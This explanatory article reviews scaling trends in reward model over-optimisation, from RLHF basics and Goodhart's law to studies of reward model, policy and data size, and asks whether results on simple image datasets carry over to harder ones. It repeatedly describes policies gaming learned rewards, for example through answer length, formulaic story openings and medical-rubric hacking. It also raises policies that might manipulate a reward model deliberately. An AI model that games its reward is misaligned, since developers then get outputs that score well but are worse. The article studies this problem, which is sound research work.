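# Do scaling trends in reward model over-optimisation hold from simple to complex datasets?

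## What is reward model over-optimisation, and what would it mean for a trend to hold?

A reward model is a neural network that scores an output, such as a summary or a picture, by estimating how good people would find it. Developers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good summary, though almost anyone can pick the better of two. The network learns from many of these choices. A second model, the policy, produces the outputs and is trained to get high scores from the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a standard step in making chat assistants.

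The score is an imperfect estimate of real quality. Optimising a policy against it usually improves the policy at first. With further optimisation, the score keeps rising while real quality levels off and then drops, which is called over-optimisation. The learned score is the proxy reward, and the measure an experiment treats as true quality is the gold reward.

Most careful measurements of over-optimisation come from language models, where every run takes a lot of compute. Experiments on small image datasets such as MNIST take much less. Whether we can reasonably assume that a pattern found there carries over to harder data depends a good deal on what we mean by "carries over".

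### From pairs of outputs to a score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI showed paid labellers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. They built their reward model from a language model that could already write summaries, adding a final layer that outputs one number, the score $r$.

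To get from scores to choices they needed a rule for how likely a judge is to pick one output over another. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, derives step by step. Each item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into a statement about scores:

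$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of $i$'s lead over $j$, written $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. OpenAI built InstructGPT this way, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) equivalently describes the difference between two scores as the log of the odds that a labeller prefers one output to the other.

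Training then adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For each pair the network pays a penalty, the logistic loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen output scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The loss is therefore largest when the reward model scores the rejected output far above the chosen one.

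This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. A raw reward therefore has no natural zero, and researchers have to choose one. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries average 0. Other groups set the zero at the starting policy. This choice matters when comparing datasets, because a reward of 1.5 on one is not necessarily equivalent to a reward of 1.5 on another.

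The labels are noisy. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

### Pushing a policy towards the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This doesn't change the policy's weights.

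Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, PPO) makes high-scoring outputs more likely next time. Stiennon and colleagues did not feed in the bare score. For a post $x$ and a summary $y$ they used

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y|x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It also keeps the policy near the sort of summaries on which the reward model was trained.

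By varying $\beta$, they trained policies that optimised the reward model's score to different degrees, and they asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the labellers' preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two were anti-correlated. This is direct evidence from human judges, though it comes from one task and an early version of their reward model. The effect does not depend on the score being a neural network, because they also saw it with ROUGE, an automatic metric that compares a summary with a reference text. Under best-of-n, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level when they optimised for ROUGE than when they optimised for the reward models.

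Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, which is easily confused with it. A model that overfits does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that over-optimises gets better at the proxy, even on new prompts, but these gains no longer bring it closer to the goal.

### How far the policy has moved

To plot quality against the amount of optimisation, one needs a measure of that amount. The usual choice is the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy:

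$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right]$$

To calculate the KL divergence, we work out how many times likelier each of the new policy's outputs has become than it was under the old policy, take the logarithms, and average them. If the policy hasn't changed, the result is zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat means that the outputs have typically become about 2.7 times likelier.

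For best-of-n there is a formula, and a short derivation shows where it comes from. Line up everything the starting policy might produce in order of proxy reward, and let $u$ be the fraction that falls below a given output. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, which is also the factor by which selection has made that output likelier. The average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ over selected outputs comes to

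$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 4 this is 1.386 − 0.75, or about 0.64 nats. For n = 1,000 it is 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. Once n is large, each additional nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples, so even n = 60,000 gives only about 10 nats.

The derivation relies on an unstated assumption that the policy almost never produces the same output twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that without this assumption the formula is an upper bound and can be badly off. In the paper's example, a policy has two equally likely outputs, so its true KL divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The gap is small when n² times the probability of the most likely output is much less than 1. At n = 1,000, this condition requires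 every output to have a probability far below one in a million.

Long text answers usually meet that condition, but a toy task may not. If a policy chose among ten equally likely outputs, its KL divergence could reach at most log 10, about 2.3, but the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. Using the formula would make the toy curve look stretched next to the curve from a richer task, for reasons unrelated to the reward models. Image generators mostly avoid this problem because any exact picture is very improbable, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to continuous outputs like those of diffusion models, a common type of image generator.

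KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further in KL than best-of-n does for the same improvement, so a comparison of datasets should use the same method for each.

### A model in place of the human judges

The human experiment above gives a rough curve. Fitting equations to it requires many more points, and each point needs many labels because the differences in quality are small. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoids the cost of this labelling by running the experiment without human labellers.

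"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" takes a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treats its score as the truth. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from the policy, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. A tenth of these comparisons were held back for testing, and the rest were used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A policy was then optimised against a proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO. The gold model also scored the outputs at each stage, but the policy never received that score. As optimisation continued, the proxy reward went up, while the gold reward went up and then down. The highest point on the gold curve is called the gold peak.

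The gold model has to be much bigger than the proxies. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the size difference represents the fact that human preferences are too complicated for a limited-capacity network to capture. They rebuilt the set-up with openly available models, using a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of up to 1.3 billion, and qualitatively reproduced the main results. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75% of the time.

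The set-up leaves out the gap between the labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They add that reward models may be similar to one another in ways that they are not similar to people, which would make a gold model easier for a proxy to imitate than a human judge. An image experiment with a gold model has both problems.

### Why the gold reward falls

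The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, he wrote that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later.

Goodhart's law is too broad to be very useful as an explanation. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four mechanisms, two of which matter for reward models of this kind.

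Regressional Goodhart is selection on noise. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus random error. The outputs with the highest proxy rewards will then tend to be good, and will also tend to be lucky. Garrabrant, in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post from which the classification grew, uses basketball: height helps, but a random person of seven feet is probably a worse player than the best player, who in his example stands 6′3″. If the gold reward and the error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

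$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

points of gold reward. With equal variances, half of what the policy seems to gain is real. That is disappointing, but the gold reward still never turns down. Somebody who faced only this kind of noise should go on picking the highest score.

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation moves into regions where the proxy is wrong. Garrabrant's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, who needed leg braces to walk. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example for language models. If longer answers were always better in the training examples, the reward model may score length itself highly, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps.

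Garrabrant also gives a thought experiment that amounts to best-of-n sampling. The proxy and the goal are two correlated normal variables, but only points inside a large circle are possible. Some points are drawn, and the one with the highest proxy value is selected. At first, drawing more points improves both values. With enough draws, though, the selected point is at the edge of the circle where the proxy is largest, and the goal is back at its average there, because the outcome now depends on the circle's boundary rather than the correlation.

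Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their gold curves mainly to the extremal mechanism. This reading is reasonable but not the only possible one, because it assumes that the noise doesn't have heavy tails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, considered independent error with heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but not exponentially rare. As one selects for higher proxy reward, the expected true value then falls back to its level without selection, so noise alone can undo the gains. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are even negatively correlated among the top proxy values.

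Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two open language reward models were mostly consistent with light tails, which favours the extremal explanation. But they also think that error and quality are probably not independent in practice, so their theorems do not settle which explanation is right. Results from two language reward models are also weak evidence about a reward model for images.

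The distinction matters for whether a trend found on one dataset will hold on another. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. One can estimate noise of a known size from ordinary outputs and correct for it. An extremal failure depends on what lies outside the training examples, which ordinary outputs reveal much less about and which may well differ between datasets.

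### Three image datasets

Machine learning researchers often use three datasets of labelled images, which they commonly rank from easy to hard.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28 × 28, greyscale | 10 | 70,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 60,000 |
| ImageNet (2012 competition version) | photographs of objects and animals | varies, often cropped to 224 × 224, colour | 1,000 | about 1.28 million for training |

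An MNIST image consists of 784 numbers, a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072, and a cropped ImageNet photograph of about 150,000. The content of ImageNet photographs also makes them harder to classify. MNIST digits are centred on a plain background, while an ImageNet photograph may show a dog half hidden behind a sofa, and many of ImageNet's thousand classes are closely related breeds or species.

All three are classification datasets and contain no preferences, so anyone studying reward models on them has to decide what makes one picture better than another and build a gold reward that scores pictures that way.

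Starting with simple datasets mostly saves money. Measuring a trend takes a grid of runs, with several reward model sizes, several amounts of data and several random seeds for each. In language, Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on an A100 (a data-centre graphics processor) to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Stiennon and colleagues spent about 320 GPU-days on reinforcement learning for their largest policy. A small network learns MNIST in minutes on an ordinary computer, so a student can run the whole grid, fix any bugs and run it again.

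But a dataset can be too easy for studying over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit posts rather than the more commonly used news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, because simple copying already does very well on news. Their labellers even preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary. When a trivial method is nearly as good as any other, optimising against a reward model has little room to improve or worsen the summaries.

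### Four things that "the trend holds" can mean

Gao and colleagues ran their main experiments in one environment, InstructGPT, and wrote that confirming the results elsewhere would be "extremely valuable". They did see visually similar curves in WebGPT, a question-answering system. Confirming the results could mean any of the following, from the weakest claim to the strongest.

1. The gold reward rises and then falls on every dataset.
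2. The same formula fits the gold curve on every dataset, with coefficients that may differ.
3. Those coefficients depend on model size and data size in the same way on every dataset.
4. Numbers fitted on an easy dataset predict what happens on a hard one.

Claim 1 is harder to test than it sounds, because a run that stops early may end before the true reward starts to fall. Best-of-1,000 sampling reaches a KL divergence of less than 6 nats, and with a good proxy the true reward might peak beyond that. Any report of no over-optimisation on MNIST should therefore include how far the policy was optimised against the proxy.

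Claim 2 is harder to meet, though perhaps not by as much as it seems, because Gao and colleagues fitted their gold curves with formulas that have two adjustable coefficients, and such formulas can fit many hump-shaped curves. Their best-of-n fit is convincing because they chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. A claim that the same formula works for pictures should be tested in the same way.

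Claim 3 is about how fast results improve as the reward model grows. In language, making the reward model ten times larger might delay the fall by a certain proportion. If that proportion is similar on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a researcher can learn from the simpler dataset how much a larger reward model helps, even though the curves are in different positions.

Only claim 4 would let someone set a stopping point on a hard dataset without seeing its gold curve. It requires the coefficients either to be equal across datasets or to change by a known rule, such as one based on data complexity. It also faces the problem that rewards have no natural zero. Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's reward to 0 and rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. This makes rewards nominally comparable, but one standard deviation of "looks like a seven" is not obviously equivalent to one standard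 deviation of "helpful answer". The position of the gold peak avoids this difficulty, because shifting or stretching the gold reward changes the peak's height but not the KL divergence at which it occurs. That position is therefore probably the fairest quantity to predict from an easy dataset.

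## How does over-optimisation change with the size of the models?

With a larger reward model, a policy can gain more gold reward before it starts to over-optimise. A larger policy starts from better outputs and has less to gain, and experiments disagree about whether it over-optimises sooner. The standard formulas for over-optimisation come from the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues.

### The 2022 experiment

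All the models came from the GPT-3 family. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned from human-written examples to follow instructions. In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues kept this policy and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed and changed only the size of the proxy, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

The researchers also trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, but excluded them because they were barely better than chance at picking the preferred answer and didn't fit the trend. The size trend therefore applies only to reward models large enough to have learned something. A much smaller network would probably reach that point on MNIST, so we shouldn't expect parameter counts to be comparable across the two tasks.

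The published curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, the proxy's top answer was about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. That is higher than the score for the sponge, which is the correct answer, so the gold model's scores are evidently imperfect too.

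### Two formulas for the gold reward

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. Gao and colleagues use the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. They found that the gold reward $R$ follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-n, and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

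for reinforcement learning. The starting policy has $R = 0$. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method and may differ from one proxy to the next. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ that set the strength of the KL penalty in the previous section.)

Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold reward rises at first and $\beta$ how fast the gains erode. The erosion grows with $d^2$ in the best-of-n formula and more slowly, with $d \log d$, in the reinforcement learning formula. This is consistent with reinforcement learning using far more KL to reach the same level of optimisation.

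The second formula can't be right for very small $d$, because its slope at zero is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, which has a finite slope at zero, but it extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried power laws, which need a third coefficient, and the best of these was close to the logarithmic formula. They chose both formulas because they fit the data, without deriving them from a theory. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since shown that the early rise with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ is expected if gold rewards are normally distributed.

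The reinforcement learning formula was tested less strictly than the best-of-n formula, which had correctly predicted new data at larger n. The researchers fitted its coefficients to the early part of each curve and compared the result with the rest, but they had already seen the full curves when they chose the formula. Both tests check predictions for more optimisation, not for larger models. The paper does not report using the smaller proxies to predict the 3-billion-parameter proxy's curve, a test readers would want before trusting the size trend.

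They had less success fitting the proxy reward. It looked roughly linear in $d$, but a straight line fitted it badly, and their fits were systematically too low when extrapolated to high KL. This is inconvenient because a developer outside this kind of experiment can see the proxy reward but not the gold one.

### Where the gold peak is

The formulas give the position and height of the gold peak. For best-of-n, the slope of $\alpha d - \beta d^2$ is $\alpha - 2\beta d$. Setting this to zero gives the position, and substituting that back into the formula gives the height:

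$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(A figure caption in the 2022 paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but that expression is the peak's position.)

For example, suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The gold reward then peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Reaching that divergence takes about 1,400 samples, according to the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n.

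| n (invented example) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With coefficients like these, over-optimisation by best-of-n is hard to notice. The first ten samples bring most of the gain in gold reward. An experiment that stopped at n = 1,000 would show no fall, and even at n = 60,000 the gold reward is only 7% below its peak. The whole gain disappears only when $d$ reaches 5, which takes about 200 billion samples.

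For reinforcement learning, the slope of $\alpha d - \beta d \log d$ is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$. This is zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and at that point the bracket in the formula equals $\beta$, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta\, d_{\text{peak}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ (also invented), the gold reward peaks at 1.79 when $d = 4.5$, where the KL divergence is about 20 nats. It returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which for any coefficients is 2.7 times the peak's $d$ and 7.4 times its KL divergence.

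Predicting the peak from these expressions also requires a precise estimate of $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 10% lower than in the examples, the peak's height for best-of-n rises from 1.25 to 1.39, and the number of samples needed to reach it rises from 1,400 to about 6,100. For reinforcement learning, the height rises from 1.79 to 2.13, and the peak moves from 20 nats to 35.

A modest error in $\beta$ on an easy dataset would therefore put the predicted peak on a hard dataset far from the true one. But the curve is flat near its top, so in the reinforcement learning example, stopping at 35 nats when the true peak was at 20 would lose only about 5% of the peak gold reward. A test of whether trends transfer should report both the distance between the predicted and true peaks and the gold reward lost by stopping at the predicted one.

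### What a larger reward model changes

As the proxies got larger, $\beta$ fell smoothly for both optimisation methods. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy size, so only $\beta$ varies with proxy size. For best-of-n, $\alpha$ also changed smoothly with size.

The trends were approximately logarithmic, so going from 3 million to 30 million parameters changes a coefficient by about as much as going from 300 million to 3 billion. According to the peak formulas for reinforcement learning, if $\alpha$ stays the same and $\beta$ falls, the peak comes later and is higher. The peak's position is exponential in $\alpha/\beta$, so it should move a lot.

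Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in $\beta$ as better robustness. On their account, $\beta$ mostly reflects extremal Goodhart, and a larger proxy makes fewer bad mistakes on unfamiliar outputs. They attribute the gap between $\alpha$ and the slope of the proxy reward to regressional Goodhart. This reading is plausible, but a good fit doesn't establish it, since two mechanisms could easily contribute to the same term.

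The logarithmic trend also cannot continue indefinitely. If $\beta$ drops by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in proxy size, it eventually reaches zero, and the formula then gives a gold reward that never falls, which is implausible for a proxy trained on a finite number of comparisons. The trend describes proxies between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and is weak evidence about much larger ones.

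Every fitted coefficient comes from InstructGPT, so the experiment also can't show whether $\beta$ would fall at the same rate on another task, as claim 3 in the previous section requires.

### Larger policies and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of policy size by comparing the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one. They optimised both against a 12-million-parameter proxy, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and improved less.

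The larger and smaller policies reached their peak gold rewards at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both. The larger policy therefore did not find the proxy's flaws sooner, as one might expect a more capable policy to do. It was not changing faster either, since it had a lower KL divergence than the smaller policy after the same number of training steps.

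Gao and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is mathematically similar to Bayesian inference, in which the starting policy is the prior and the reward is the evidence. A larger policy may be a better prior, in that it models more accurately how people write good answers, without applying more optimisation pressure to the reward model.

This result comes from two policy sizes, one five times larger than the other, while the largest proxy was a thousand times larger than the smallest. The paper acknowledges that testing more policy sizes could reveal trends. It also warns that these policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the scaling laws may not hold for policies that can.

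The researchers tested the widely used KL penalty by varying its strength with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to where it started. But at any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, so its effect on gold reward was equivalent to stopping the training early. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. For this reason, they set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs.

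They say this finding could be particularly sensitive to training settings, most of which they left at their defaults. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in each update, which acts as an implicit penalty even when the explicit penalty is zero. The implicit penalty seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than the explicit one, and they do not know why.

### Training on preferences without a separate reward model

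Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of outputs. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the fact that the best possible policy for a reward $r$, with a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{init}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y|x)}$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we subtract the scores of two answers to the same prompt. We can then put the difference into the logistic loss for reward models:

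$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}\right)$$

Training on this loss changes the policy, which is also an implicit reward model. There is no separate proxy to exploit, so it isn't obvious that over-optimisation should happen.

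Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that over-optimisation does happen in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained openly available Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 pairs of summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with other loss functions, and ran each method at seven penalty strengths. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset (the win rate) over 256 held-out posts.

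With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. When the penalty was weak, the win rate of the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

At the same penalty strengths, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the larger models, had low win rates and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation, and showed little or none with IPO.

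Rafailov and colleagues also found a possible reason. Summary length alone explained much more of the implicit reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. They hypothesise that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features such as length, which then mislead it on unfamiliar outputs. But length can't be the whole explanation, because correcting for it in the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

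The difference between the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models may not contradict the 2022 finding that policy size matters little. In DPO, the policy and the implicit reward model are the same network, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. The difference could come entirely from the size of the reward model, which would agree with the 2022 results, but the experiment can't separate this effect from that of policy size.

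The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support the claim that quality rises and then falls as $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ increases, but they don't favour either of the 2022 formulas over the other, so the good fit is only weak support for claim 2.

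### Newer evidence on reward model size

In most later experiments, larger reward models were harder to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compared reward models of several sizes on a 7-billion-parameter policy. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its score partly by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer lengths were much more stable and the final policy was better. Gao and colleagues had used this exploitation of length to illustrate extremal Goodhart, and here it weakened as the reward model grew, at a scale well beyond theirs.

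*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment. Its reward models, or judges, are language models that pick the better of two short stories instead of scoring each one. Raychev et al. first trained a gold model of 32 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the preferred one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label the training data for smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. During training, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, a judge picked one, and the policy was updated with DPO.

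Some judges gave only a verdict ("Answer-Only"), while others wrote out their reasoning first ("Thinking"). The results are Elo ratings calculated from the gold model's verdicts on pairs of stories. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and Answer-Only judges, the best rating rose from 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,549 with 8 billion and 1,719 with 14 billion, so making the judge larger than the policy helped. Across all the policies with Answer-Only judges, a fitted trend gives about 136 points for each doubling of the judge's size. On the usual Elo scale, a 136-point lead means winning about 69% of comparisons.

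The trend was less regular with Thinking judges, and the 8-billion-parameter judge scored slightly higher than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,507 against 1,451). Thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test set, but they produced worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary examples therefore does not reliably predict how well a policy optimised against it will perform, even when accuracy improves with size.

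There are reasons to be cautious about the ratings. In one setting with an Answer-Only judge, 94% of the policy's highest-rated stories began with the same line, which few readers would consider good writing. When Raychev and colleagues had another language model compare stories from the two kinds of judge, it chose the Answer-Only ones in 42 of 80 cases, close to the 40 expected by chance. Their trend was fitted to 16 configurations and has not been used to predict new ones.

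Larger reward models may also need more data to benefit from their size. *SoliReward* (2025) found that the accuracy of reward models for generated video improved a lot between 1 and 8 billion parameters but little between 8 and 14 billion. On unfamiliar videos, the largest model separated good examples from bad ones less clearly than the 8-billion-parameter model, possibly because it had overfitted. The experiment measured how well the reward models judged videos and did not trace gold curves, so it is only indirect evidence about over-optimisation. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a smooth trend with model size continues when the dataset stays fixed.

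### Newer evidence on policy size

The finding that larger policies gain less also holds at larger scales. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), the average improvement from training against a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters.

It is less clear whether larger policies over-optimise more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, with a weak model checking each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models then checked the same answers. The panel rated the larger policies higher. But among the criteria that the weak model newly credited, the share that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate for all three sizes. This closely resembles the 2022 result, which compared two policy sizes and used a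 very different kind of reward.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in models that answer questions about images, the rate of reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing the task well) fell as the trained model grew to 32 billion parameters. The largest model's rate was still 11.9%, even with the better of two reward designs.

In the stories experiment, by contrast, the larger policies peaked earlier. Raychev and colleagues trained policies of four sizes with the same 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge. The policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when the recorded training ended, after about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion one around step 130. With a 4-billion-parameter Answer-Only judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450, so the early peak depends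 on the judge as well as the policy's size.

These peaks are measured in training steps, whereas the 2022 peaks are measured in KL divergence. A policy that changes faster could peak at an earlier step but at the same KL divergence. In the 2022 experiment, though, the larger policy changed more slowly. If that was also true here, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at a lower KL divergence than the smaller ones, and the 2022 finding does not hold for this task. The KL records from the stories experiment are too incomplete to check this. Until someone repeats the comparison with reliable KL measurements, it is safer to treat the small effect of policy size as a result about InstructGPT than as a general rule.

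## How does it change with the amount of preference data?

Each doubling of the preference dataset raises the gold peak by a small, gradually shrinking amount. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that more data helps, but they did not find a clean formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula in 2026 that fits their measurements well, though their experiment varied other things besides the number of comparisons.

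### The 2022 results

Gao and colleagues kept the proxy at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They also ran every combination of proxy size and dataset size for best-of-n. More data gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also changed with dataset size, but Gao and colleagues write that these trends are "not as cleanly described" as those for reward model size.

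Gao and colleagues also found that with fewer than "around 2,000 comparisons", proxies of every size did barely better than chance, and optimising against them brought little gold reward. Above that threshold, every proxy improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not need much less data to pass the threshold, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and could be an artefact of their set-up.

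A small dataset also means few training steps, so the threshold might have come from too little training rather than too few comparisons. To check, the researchers trained some proxies for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693.

| Training data | Loss on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
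| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

The extra passes did not change the gold reward, while four times as many new comparisons raised it substantially. The proxies were evidently limited by the amount of information in the data rather than by the number of training steps.

Gao and colleagues also hypothesised that two proxies with the same held-out loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. Such a rule would be useful because held-out loss is easy to measure, but it is unlikely to work across datasets, because the lowest achievable loss depends on how noisy the labels are. Their labels contained no noise, so a perfect proxy could bring the loss close to zero. If judges picked the better answer only 75% of the time on every pair, even a perfect proxy would have a loss of 0.56. The stories experiment also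 casts doubt on the rule, because the more accurate judges usually produced worse policies.

### Two limits on the gain

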